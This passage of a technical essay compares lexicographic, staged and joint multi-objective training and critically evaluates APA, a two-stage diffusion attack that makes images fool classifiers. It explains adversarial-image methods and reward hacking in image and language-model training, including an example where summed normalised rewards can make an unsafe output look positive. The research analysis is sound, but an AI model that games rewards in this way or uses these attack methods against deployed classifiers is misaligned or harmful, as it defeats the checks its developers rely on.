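Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, goes further than a conditional reward. The optimiser maximises the first objective and uses the second only to choose among solutions that are equally good on the first. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed reinforcement-learning algorithms for this and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. They also used the algorithms to impose safety constraints by giving safety the higher priority.

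Strict priority works badly when two objectives conflict and both vary continuously, because any gain in the first outweighs any loss in the second. Among the four images, it selects the heavy blur if attack success comes first and the faint change if similarity does.

Ranking the objectives strictly works much better when many solutions tie on the first one. If the attack objective is only whether the classifier is wrong, every successful image ties, and the second objective selects the one closest to the original. This is the smallest-change problem that Carlini and Wagner tried to solve. Putting similarity first would still be useless, because the untouched photograph is the only perfect match.

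Gong, Liu and Liu (2021) developed a gradient method for strict priority in *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*. They describe such an ordering as an extreme case of constrained optimisation, in which the secondary loss f may fall only within the set of solutions that minimise the main loss g. Each step moves against

∇f + λ × ∇g, where λ = max(0, (φ − ∇f · ∇g) ÷ ‖∇g‖²).

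Here ∇ means the gradient, and φ, the dynamic barrier, sets how fast g must fall. The formula gives the smallest λ that achieves this rate. For example, suppose there is one variable, g has slope 2 and φ is 1. If f has slope 1, a step that lowers f already lowers g fast enough, so λ is zero. If f has slope −1, the two losses conflict and λ is 0.75. The combined slope is then 0.5, so the step lowers g and raises f.

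The multiplier methods in the previous section build up λ over many steps, which can make it overshoot. The dynamic barrier method calculates λ afresh from the current gradients, and can also enforce a limit instead of a strict minimum. *Text2Data* (2024) uses it to train a generator on a small labelled dataset while keeping its loss on a larger unlabelled one below a threshold. When the unlabelled loss exceeds the threshold, reducing it takes priority, and the labelled data influence the step only as far as they don't interfere with that reduction.

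### Separate normalisation in image generation

Several image projects adopted GDPO or a similar method in 2026. *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train small language models that rewrite prompts, without changing the image generator. *AesCode* (2026) applied it to seven rewards for code that draws images, leaving out any that didn't apply to a given output.

In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used separate normalisation on a larger scale. They trained an image generator with rewards for prompt matching, aesthetics and portraits, and normalised each reward within the group of images generated for each prompt. They then added the normalised rewards using weights that sum to 1 and vary by type of picture, so the portrait reward counts more for portraits. The generator's overall score on an automatic benchmark rose from 55.2 to 57.8, and its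 rating from human votes also improved. These gains can't be credited to separate normalisation, because Xu and colleagues don't compare it with adding the rewards before normalising.

Separate normalisation didn't prevent reward hacking. When *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained on all 40 denoising steps, the pictures deteriorated within a few iterations. Training on only some of the steps, mostly early ones that set the overall layout, slowed this down. The paper also adds other safeguards, including rewards that depend on the prompt and a veto against reward hacking.

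Normalising within each prompt's group may encourage hacking. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that it miscalibrates the advantages in GRPO-style training. If all the pictures for a prompt are almost equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences, or errors in the reward, into strong signals. The criticism concerns GRPO, but GDPO also normalises within each group, separately for each reward. The original problem may be milder in image generation, because the code for Flow-GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, according to *CANDOR* (2026). An output that earns two rewards then keeps a larger advantage than an output that earns one.

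Another objection comes from work on language models. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that GDPO can give an unsafe output a positive advantage if its other rewards are high enough. For example, if one of four outputs breaks a safety rule, its normalised safety reward is −1.5. If it is also the only one to complete the task, it gains 1.5, and a slight lead on a third reward makes the total positive. Any weighted sum can have this problem. A conditional reward avoids it by withholding the other rewards from unsafe outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness, after four versions of GDPO failed to beat a conditional baseline. Its brief logs are weak evidence against GDPO, since one of the four runs crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory.

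Xu and colleagues also separated objectives by task. They trained one model to generate pictures and another to edit them, then trained a third to imitate whichever suited each request. In their examples, the third model's pictures followed prompts more accurately and preserved faces better than those from a model trained on both tasks at once, but they give no measurements for this comparison. They still trained each specialised model on a weighted sum.

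## When one stage after another differs from a sum

With the right KL penalty, training on one reward to completion and then on the other produces exactly the same model as training on a weighted sum. This is true even though no single score ever contains both rewards, which makes staging seem like a stronger separation than normalising or conditioning them. If staging does better than a sum, the order alone can't be the reason.

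### Two routes to the same model

Suppose a generator starts by producing each image y with probability p₀(y). The first stage tunes it to maximise

average r − b₁ × KL(π, p₀),

where π is the tuned model, r is the first reward and b₁ is the size of the penalty. The best model is

π₁(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ b₁) ÷ Z₁,

where Z₁ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the quantity being maximised equals b₁ × log Z₁ − b₁ × KL(π, π₁). The first term is fixed, and KL is never negative and is zero only when π and π₁ are identical.

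The second stage tunes for another reward, g, with a penalty of size b₂ for moving away from π₁. The same formula applies with π₁ as the starting point, so the result is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ b₁ + g(y) ÷ b₂).

A single run on the weighted sum r + (b₁ ÷ b₂) × g, with a penalty of b₁ for moving away from p₀, gives the same distribution as the two stages. Reversing the stages doesn't change the distribution, as long as each reward keeps its own penalty.

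This example uses three invented images. Image A fools the classifier but is visually ruined (attack 1, quality 0), image B is intact but does not fool the classifier (attack 0, quality 1), and image C scores 0.8 on both. The generator starts by producing each equally often, and b₁ and b₂ are both 1. The anchor is the model from which the KL penalty measures distance.

| Training | A | B | C | Average quality | Average attack |
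|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Quality only | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Quality, then attack anchored to the first result | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Weighted sum | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Quality, then attack anchored to the original model | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.76 |

When the original model is the anchor, the attack stage erases the gains from the quality stage. The result is the same as tuning for attack alone, and average quality ends lower than it started. Quality came first in both staged runs, so the choice of anchor rather than the order of the stages explains why the other run preserved quality.

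Even with the right anchor, average quality falls from 0.76 to 0.64 during the attack stage. Optimising the weighted sum gives exactly the same compromise. A drop in the first objective during the second stage therefore doesn't show that staging did worse than joint training would have. Showing that requires a comparison with a joint run.

This kind of staging also has the same weaknesses as a weighted sum. If the generator initially produced the four candidates from the first section equally often, no choice of penalties would make the recoloured background the most probable.

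The exact match between staged optimisation and the weighted sum is specific to KL, which turns rewards into exponents that add up. With a χ² penalty of size 1 in each stage, the three images end with probabilities of 0.289, 0.295 and 0.417, while the weighted sum gives 0.300, 0.300 and 0.400. Reversing the stages swaps the first two figures, so the order has a small effect.

### A method built on the equivalence

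Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, use this result to train a language model for helpfulness and then for safety. They want to maximise helpfulness minus a KL penalty while keeping average safety above a limit. If some model exceeds that limit by a margin, as one that refuses risky requests would, there is a multiplier λ such that maximising a weighted sum, with weight λ on safety, solves the problem. They prove that training for helpfulness with a KL penalty of β, then for safety with a penalty of β ÷ λ measured from the first-stage model, gives the same solution.

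Separate stages can use different data and training methods. The main method here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers that people have compared and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against a reference model. The reference model is the anchor, so the second stage only has to use the model from the first stage as its reference. The experiments also included KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

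The method has bounds on how far the final model can fall short in reward and safety. These contain a term that grows exponentially with the errors in the estimated rewards and in λ, divided by β. For example, a combined error of 0.1 with β at 0.1 contributes a factor of e², or about 7.4. The bounds also assume that training reaches the exact optimum for the estimated rewards, so they don't cover a stage that stops early.

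GPT-4 judged versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on 129 harmless prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for safety. Training with DPO for helpfulness and then safety scored higher on both than Safe RLHF, the joint method with a multiplier described earlier. But Safe RLHF also uses reinforcement learning with separate reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging. The training method matters, since using KTO instead of DPO for the safety stage made the results much worse.

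Reversing the stages usually gave comparable models, as the theory predicts, but some settings showed noticeable gaps. Wachi and colleagues suspect incomplete optimisation or limits on what the model can represent. Mismatched penalties may also have contributed. The first stage used a β of 0.1 when training for helpfulness and 0.01 when training for safety, but the theory predicts identical results only if each quality keeps the same penalty in both orders.

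Staging doesn't remove the need to choose λ. Wachi and colleagues train the safety stage with a deliberately large λ, then average the resulting network's parameters with those of the helpfulness-only model. This avoids a separate training run for each value of λ, and it worked better than averaging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety.

### What changes in practice

Many developers now leave the KL penalty out of reinforcement learning. Without that penalty, the generator in the three-image example would produce only image A if the attack stage ran to completion. Stopping the stage early can still preserve some quality.

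Suppose each step multiplies the probability of each image by exp(0.1 × attack) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from the quality-only model, ten steps give A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, the same as the anchored stage. After 50 steps, the probabilities are 0.54, 0.01 and 0.45, and average quality has fallen to 0.37. The length of the second stage therefore acts as a weight on its reward, even if nobody intended it to.

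Limiting movement in the second stage can produce a result that a plain weighted sum can't. In the earlier cosine and sine example, suppose the first stage minimises distortion and the attack stage may then increase x by at most π/6. The attack stage stops at a distortion of 0.5, which no fixed weight selects. The limit is a constraint that an attacker could impose without a separate first stage, since the untouched photograph is already available.

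A limit on KL is less useful for a generator that can produce any distribution. The best model within the limit is still π₁(y) × exp(g(y) ÷ b₂), rescaled, for some b₂. The limit determines b₂ automatically, but a weighted sum could give the same result.

Training different parameters in each stage can partly protect the first stage's work, but not completely, because the output depends on all the parameters. *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (2026) taught language models a new language by training the front and rear layers in separate stages, which halved memory use. Overall performance fell only slightly, but the layers trained first tended to lose more. When the rear layers were trained first, performance on tasks such as translating into the new language dropped by almost 10%.

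The first stage can also change which solutions are easy to reach. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that learned a broad rule before its exceptions with models that learned the final rule directly. The staged models often did better, and the paper suggests that finding a rule and its exceptions at the same time may be harder. But the result depended on the model and the update method. For the OLMo models, staging usually worked better when training updated all parameters, but direct learning worked better under LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Both groups received the same number of updates on the final rule, so the staged models apparently had more training in total.

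### When the second stage undoes the first

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, argue that sequential training is worse than joint training. They study DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They prove that when DPO is followed by fine-tuning, on some datasets the final model stays a fixed distance from the best weighted sum of the two objectives, however long both stages run. This holds for every weighting that gives both objectives some weight.

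This doesn't contradict Wachi and colleagues' theorem, because the fine-tuning stage, like an attack stage without an anchor, has no penalty for moving away from the DPO result. The proof also shows only that such datasets exist, not that typical datasets behave this way.

Fernando and colleagues argue that even a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting, because the two stages use different data. The objection has some merit, because a penalty measured on the second stage's prompts doesn't directly protect the model's answers to the first stage's prompts, which updates to shared parameters can change. The equivalence avoids this problem by assuming the model can set every probability separately.

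Their alternative, ALRIGHT, picks one of the two objectives at random for each step. On average, these steps follow the gradient of the weighted sum, and under their assumptions the distance from the sum's optimum shrinks towards zero. MAXRIGHT instead trains on whichever objective has the larger weighted shortfall. They compared both methods with sequential training and a direct weighted sum on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to those in a test dataset.

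| Method | Mostly fine-tuning | Equal emphasis | Mostly DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Weighted sum | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were much closer, all between 72% and 76%. The weighted sum took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while the alternating methods added little time. This is good evidence against ordinary sequential training on these data, though it doesn't test a second stage designed to match a weighted sum.

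In a smaller model, Fernando and colleagues also varied how often MAXRIGHT compared the two shortfalls. It stayed close to a balanced solution when it compared them at every step, but swung back and forth between the objectives when it compared them only every 1,000 steps. The difference between joint and staged training is therefore partly one of degree, and long blocks of training on one objective cause the swings.

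*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also found an advantage for joint training, although its objectives needn't conflict. It trained models on language, image understanding and image generation, using the same total amount of data each time. None of the six possible orders for training on them in sequence matched joint training on visual tasks. Mixing 12.5% of earlier data into later stages helped slightly but left a large gap.

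Forgetting is often only partial. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. It measured the reward margin, which is how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred answer than the original model does. During the helpfulness stage, the harmlessness margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707, while accuracy on helpfulness rose from 38.1% to 57.8%. A weighted sum might have led to a similar loss, as in the three-image example, so the fall in the margin alone doesn't count against staging.

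### Staged reinforcement learning

NVIDIA has used staged reinforcement learning on a large scale. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models on human preferences, precise instructions, mathematics, programming and software repair, in that order, with no KL penalty. Separate stages let them tune the settings for each task, and quick checks of mathematical answers didn't have to wait for slow tests of code.

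Two of the stages conflicted. The table shows an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores as it went through them. IFEval tests whether answers obey precise instructions such as word limits, and ArenaHard estimates how much people would like the answers.

| Stage completed | IFEval | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Human preferences | 45.5 | 89.9 | 75.1 |
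| Precise instructions | 83.3 | 86.3 | 72.3 |

The preference stage greatly reduced obedience to instructions, and the next stage more than restored it with a small drop in ArenaHard score. That next stage used a conditional reward that included both objectives. An answer that broke an instruction received nothing, while one that obeyed received 1 plus a preference score scaled to between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues included preference because rewarding only obedience lowered preference scores. A badly written summary could get full marks by having the right length.

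The later stages interfered much less. Another version of the model, which can answer with or without written reasoning, scored 88.0 on ArenaHard and 90.4 on IFEval after the instruction stage, and 87.9 and 90.2 after the mathematics, programming and software repair stages.

Wang and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so it keeps producing old behaviours that still earn rewards. Their prompts also differed between stages, and most of the rewards favoured similar qualities. They warn that forgetting may still occur when rewards conflict sharply, especially on similar prompts. A staged attack on one photograph would fit that warning closely, since both stages act on the same picture and their objectives conflict.

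Wang and colleagues found that training on instructions before preferences gave much worse results. In the next version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instructions first, because their preference stage now had almost no effect on how well the model followed instructions. That stage was also much shorter, at about 30 steps instead of 800. It included a small KL penalty to protect other abilities and used a different kind of reward model, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

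Yang and colleagues didn't always separate tasks into stages. They trained science questions, tool use and structured answers together after finding that the mixture didn't reduce performance. They also added a stage to recover performance lost earlier in training, in which the model learns from the best earlier version for each type of task. On difficult ArenaHard prompts, this stage raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while ordinary preference training reached 80.7 after 160 steps. These results show that a staged system can work well, but not that it beats joint training with the same data and computation.

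Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches more directly in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained two models on mathematics and general chat, either in sequence or mixed together, for the same total number of steps. The overall score also covers instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
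|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama, chat then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama, plain mixture | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama, mixture with conflicts removed | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, mathematics then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen, chat then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen, plain mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, mixture with conflicts removed | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

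On both models, one order beat the plain mixture and the other lost to it. But the better order was different for each model, so a developer would probably have to try both orders. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on three subjects in every possible order and found a more regular pattern, in which mathematics before science consistently beat the reverse.

Cai and colleagues attribute the order effect in Qwen partly to the variety of the model's answers. Training on mathematics reduced this variety, which left less room for exploration when chat training followed. They therefore recommend starting with the subject that keeps answers more varied. Their Llama results don't fit this advice, since starting with chat led to the worst overall score in the table.

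Joint training has costs too. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a model trained on a mixture of four subjects did clearly worse than separately trained models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in programming. Training a separate model for each subject avoids the conflict but doesn't produce a single model that covers them all.

The best method overall in Cai and colleagues' comparison was still a joint one, which applies PCGrad's correction for conflicting gradients separately in each part of the network. The plain mixture in the table contained equal amounts of mathematics and chat, so a better-tuned mixture might have closed some of the gap. With twice the training time, the joint method kept improving, while training on chat and then mathematics gave worse results on both.

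## A two-stage method for adversarial images and its evidence

Jiang and colleagues presented their two-stage method, Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The published abstract keeps the claim about reward hacking. Their experiments are good evidence that APA fools more classifiers than an earlier joint method while keeping images somewhat closer to the originals, but much weaker evidence that separating the objectives is the reason.

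### The argument for two stages

Jiang and colleagues begin with a constrained problem, which is to find an image that other classifiers mislabel and that is "naturally similar" to the original. Their case for solving it in two stages has roughly five steps:

1. Fooling a classifier conflicts with preserving the picture.
2. Small changes to a diffusion model's starting noise can greatly change the picture, so an attack on the noise easily damages it.
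3. An optimiser working on a weighted sum can therefore raise its score by letting the picture deteriorate, and often ends at a degenerate solution.
4. If the attacker first trains the generator to hold on to the original picture, a later attack can succeed without losing it.
5. The result is closer to the Pareto front than the result of joint optimisation.

The first two steps are plausible, and the paper's example pictures support the second.

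The argument depends most on its third step, for which Jiang and colleagues cite *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Geirhos and colleagues. That paper is about networks that solve a task by relying on the wrong features. This problem is related to reward hacking, but the paper doesn't show that weighted sums cause reward hacking. The evidence for that has to come from Jiang and colleagues' own comparison with a one-stage version.

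APA backpropagates gradients through its rewards instead of using DPO or reinforcement learning. DPO needs pairs of better and worse adversarial images, which are hard to collect when slight changes ruin the picture. APA's developers consider reinforcement learning inefficient, and unstable when rewards conflict.

### Stage one: memorising the photograph

The first stage trains a small add-on to the diffusion model called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique for language models. It freezes the existing weights and adds a trainable correction to them, so that a layer uses

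W + B × A

in place of its weight matrix W. B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With four columns in B and four rows in A, the correction has only 8,000. For the language model GPT-3, the technique reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

APA trains a new add-on for each photograph. Jiang and colleagues warn that training all the generator's weights on one picture would be inefficient, and could make the generator forget what it had learned and produce worse images. The add-on's objective is to minimise the average of

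‖noise − predicted noise‖²

over random noise and all noise levels. This is the ordinary diffusion training loss from the first section, applied to a single photograph.

Jiang and colleagues call it a visual-similarity reward, although it never compares two finished pictures. The description is fair, because errors in the predicted noise turn directly into errors in the picture. With a as the share of the clean picture in the noisy mixture, as before,

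estimated picture − original picture = √((1 − a) ÷ a) × (noise − predicted noise).

A network that predicts the noise perfectly can recover the original photograph from any mixture of the two. With enough training, the generator nearly memorises the photograph, and many different starting noises produce something like it. The paper's example pictures support this, since they change much less under random or adversarial noise with the add-on than without it.

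Stage one therefore does more than find a good starting point. It changes the generator so that the second stage's alterations do less damage.

### Stage two: changing the starting noise

The attacker next runs the generation steps backwards to find the photograph's starting noise, then changes that noise to raise the surrogate classifier's cross-entropy. The add-on now stays fixed, and the score doesn't include similarity.

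The attack makes ten updates, each moving every value in the noise up or down by 0.04, and the total change must stay within 0.4. If this limit applies to each value separately, as the form of the updates suggests, it has no effect, because ten steps of 0.04 can't add up to more than 0.4. In that case, the number of updates limits the change, as in early stopping.

Either way, the limit restricts how far the second stage can pursue attack success. It keeps the noise near a point from which the adapted generator reproduces the photograph, so the second stage stays close to the first stage's result. But the limit applies to the noise and not to the picture, a weakness that Zhai and colleagues found in an earlier method.

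Jiang and colleagues write that APA maximises attack performance "within the optimal solution space of visual consistency". Taken literally, this gives visual consistency strict priority, so the attack may choose only among images that tie for the best similarity. The second stage does not enforce this restriction, and it gives up a good deal of similarity in the reported results.

### Results on 1,000 photographs

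The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, ten classifiers and 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet-type dataset. Each of four classifiers was used in turn as the surrogate. The quality comparison used one of these four, ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network.

The most important competing method is ACA, an earlier attack that some of the same researchers helped to develop. ACA also finds a photograph's starting noise and optimises it against a surrogate model, but it doesn't adapt the generator to the photograph first. Jiang and colleagues classify it as joint optimisation.

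APA has three versions. The first uses the same rough approximation as ACA to estimate how a change in the noise affects the final image. The second calculates this effect exactly by working back through all the denoising steps. The third also uses exact gradients but changes the encoded text prompt instead of the noise. The table includes cAdv, an older attack that recolours the photograph.

| Images | Mislabelled by the other classifiers | SSIM | LPIPS | Aesthetic score |
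|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.8% (all ten classifiers) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.99 |
| cAdv | 32.0% | 0.98 | 0.15 | 4.85 |
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.61 | 0.37 | 5.38 |
| APA, approximate gradient | 75.3% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 5.29 |
| APA, exact gradient | 88.0% | 0.69 | 0.23 | 5.39 |
| APA, prompt | 62.1% | 0.82 | 0.09 | 5.22 |

All three versions beat ACA on attack success, SSIM and LPIPS. The prompt version has the clearest advantage in similarity. It keeps the picture much closer to the original than ACA does, and also fools slightly more classifiers. Averaged over the four surrogates, the approximate version's success rate is 12.5 percentage points higher than ACA's, and the exact version's is 24.4 points higher.

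However, ACA did better than the approximate noise-based version against one transformer, Swin-B, with three of the four surrogates. It also fooled an adversarially trained transformer on 51.1% of images, compared with 45.6% for the approximate version and 42.1% for the exact one.

Stage one alone produced images with an SSIM of 0.85, and classifiers mislabelled only 7.6% of them. The attack stage then reduced SSIM to 0.67 or 0.69 when it changed the noise, and to 0.82 when it changed the prompt. The approximate version fell by 0.18 to 0.67, only 0.06 above ACA. This loss contradicts the claim that the attack stays among the most consistent images, but it doesn't prove that staging failed, because any successful attack may have to reduce similarity.

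Passing a photograph through the generator, rather than the attack itself, causes the first 0.15 of lost SSIM. An attack that edits the original directly, such as cAdv, avoids this loss.

The approximate-gradient and exact-gradient versions have the same two stages and objectives, but the exact version did better on attack success, SSIM and LPIPS. The approximate version's result therefore can't have been on the Pareto front for these measures, and part of what looked like a conflict was inefficient optimisation. ACA uses the same rough approximation and might also have improved with exact gradients. The two-stage versions also differ in the number of denoising steps (50 for the approximate one and 10 for the exact one), so the gradient may not explain the whole improvement.

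Using two stages didn't remove the need to tune the trade-off either. One setting determines how many denoising steps the attack can steer. Raising it improved the attack but made the images worse and slower to produce, so Jiang and colleagues chose ten as a compromise.

### The one-stage comparison

To test the value of separation, Jiang and colleagues built a one-stage version of APA. They removed the add-on and had the attack maximise

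attack reward − λ × ‖final latent − original latent‖,

where the latent is the compressed code for the picture. As λ increased, attack success fell and SSIM rose. They describe this as reward hacking, in ACA as well as in the one-stage version, and report that two-stage APA comes closer to the Pareto front.

The curve isn't evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires a missing or faulty measure. SSIM fell when the picture got worse, and increasing the weight on latent distance raised it again, so the similarity term worked as intended. If the optimiser had been exploiting that term, the pictures could have got worse while the latent distance stayed small.

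Any method that can trade one conflicting objective for another will produce a curve like this, even a perfect method that always reaches the Pareto front. Jiang and colleagues report no jump between two extremes, so the description doesn't suggest a non-convex front either.

The more useful finding is that two-stage APA did better than the one-stage curve. But only the two-stage version has the add-on, so the methods differ in more than the order of optimisation. The add-on changes which pictures the generator makes from a given noise, so it may improve the whole set of trade-offs between attack success and visual quality. A joint method could then benefit from it just as much.

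A toy model shows the difficulty. Suppose that without the add-on, changing the noise by an amount d gives an attack score of d and a distortion of d². The add-on makes the generator more stable, so the same change gives an attack score of 0.9d and a distortion of 0.5d². The attacker either maximises the attack score minus λ times the distortion or sets a limit on d.

| Add-on | How the attack is controlled | Attack score | Distortion |
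|---|---|---|---|
| No | Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| No | Limit of 0.5 on d | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Weighted sum, λ = 1.27 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Limit of 0.71 on d | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The add-on raises the attack score at the same distortion, and using a limit instead of a weight makes no difference. The add-on therefore accounts for the whole gain between the first row and the last, but comparing only those two rows would make separation look valuable. Jiang and colleagues make the same kind of comparison.

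A fairer test would train the add-on first in both cases, then compare an attack that has only the noise limit with one that also subtracts λ times the latent distance from its score. If the second attack did as well, the benefit would come from adapting the generator rather than from keeping similarity out of the score. The published comparison of the add-on consists of example pictures. These show that it makes the generator more stable, but not how much of APA's advantage comes from it.

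The one-stage version could also have been at a disadvantage because its penalty uses plain distance instead of squared distance. In the earlier toy model of an attack, plain distance made the result jump between extremes. A squared penalty or a capped attack reward might have given a better joint result.

There is still a reasonable argument for keeping the stages apart. Training the add-on and changing the noise together, on one combined score, would let the attack reward adjust the generator too. The generator might then learn to make images that fool the surrogate instead of learning to preserve the photograph. In APA, the attack reward never changes the add-on. Jiang and colleagues didn't test joint training, so we don't know how much separating the stages helps.

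### Over-fitting to the surrogate

The same paper contains a clearer case of reward hacking in the second stage. The attack reward comes only from the surrogate, so the optimiser can over-fit to the surrogate by exploiting peculiarities that other classifiers don't share.

Jiang and colleagues added two techniques to make the images fool other classifiers and tested APA with and without them. The table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

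| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on the others |
|---|---|---|
| ACA | 88.3% | 59.5% |
| APA, approximate gradient, neither technique | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| APA, approximate gradient, second technique only | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| APA, approximate gradient, both techniques | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| APA, exact gradient, both techniques | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| APA, prompt | 99.5% | 62.1% |

Without either technique, APA fooled the surrogate on nearly every image and the other classifiers on fewer than half. Adding the second technique lowered success on the surrogate by 4.7 points and raised success on the others by 14.1. Going the other way, the score for the surrogate rises while the result the attacker wants gets worse, which is the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition. (Success on the surrogate is itself a slightly different quantity from the cross-entropy that the attack optimises.)

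Whether this also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking depends on the baseline. The simpler attack is a large improvement over unaltered photographs, so it isn't hacking by that comparison. But it scores higher on the surrogate than the attack that uses the second technique, while doing worse at what the attacker wants.

An attack's success on the surrogate is also a poor predictor of its success on other classifiers. The last three attacks in the table all fooled the surrogate on more than 99% of images, but their success rates on other classifiers ranged from 62.1% to 88.0%.

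Separating the objectives doesn't help with this problem, because the second stage's only reward is the faulty measure. The improvement came from changing how the attack calculates its gradients. Jiang and colleagues seem to recognise the problem, because they say the second technique may also reduce "potential reward hacking". They therefore use the same term for a fault in one reward and for a conflict between two.

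The ablation also weakens the comparison with ACA. Without the two techniques, two-stage APA fooled other classifiers about 11 points less often than ACA, so staging and the add-on alone can't explain APA's higher attack success. They may have improved similarity instead, but this part of the paper reports only success rates.

### Whether the pictures look unaltered

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores can't fully measure visual consistency, and they also compare example images. In their judgement, ACA disrupts the original image's structure, cAdv makes the colours look unnatural, and APA makes subtle changes, mainly to the background.

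ACA had the lowest SSIM of all the attacks in the quality comparison, but its aesthetic score was 5.38, well above the 4.99 of the unaltered photographs. Stage one raised the score to 5.13 without any attack. A diffusion model may simply make photographs more attractive as it regenerates them, which doesn't help an attacker who needs the picture to stay the same.

SSIM has a different weakness. It mostly compares brightness and structure, so an attack that changes colours can score very well. No version of APA beats cAdv on both attack success and SSIM, because none comes near cAdv's SSIM of 0.98. However, the prompt version of APA beats cAdv on both attack success and LPIPS. Whether cAdv belongs on the Pareto front therefore depends on which similarity measure we use.

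Studies with people don't settle the question for cAdv either. The paper that introduced it, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), showed online workers an altered photograph and its original together for three seconds and asked which was realistic. They chose the cAdv image 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. The paper took this as a sign that the changes are hard to notice.

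In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with a more demanding test. They had 346 people rate photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one of six attacks, and did not necessarily see both versions of the same picture. The researchers excluded people who were found to be colour-blind or inattentive.

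Fazlija and colleagues required evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures were within 0.2 points of each other. Many studies count an attack as successful if they find no significant difference, but a small or noisy study can easily miss a real one. In one of Fazlija and colleagues' experiments, real photographs averaged 0.92, so the altered ones would have had to average between about 0.72 and 1.12. All six attacks, including cAdv and ACA, failed the test.

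The two results for cAdv aren't directly comparable. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier, which may have required larger changes to the images, and their raters had more time. Still, an attack with a reported SSIM of 0.98 failed, which is a good reason not to treat SSIM as a measure of what people notice.

Fazlija and colleagues didn't test APA. Its similarity scores are better than ACA's, but that isn't enough to conclude that people would accept its images as unaltered. The researchers also found that GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six attacks, so a model of this kind could provide a cheap first check.

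### A second group's results

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the comparison between APA and ACA in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*. They ran both attacks on the same type of dataset against eleven classifiers, averaging over the other models as surrogates. They were promoting a rival attack that queries the target classifier directly, so they had an interest in making APA look worse.

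They measured quality with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of a whole set of images with those of a reference set. A lower score is better. Unaltered photographs don't score zero here because the reference set contains different images.

| Images | Accuracy left to the classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA, approximate gradient | 28.0% | 65.2 |
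| APA, exact gradient | 17.7% | 72.0 |

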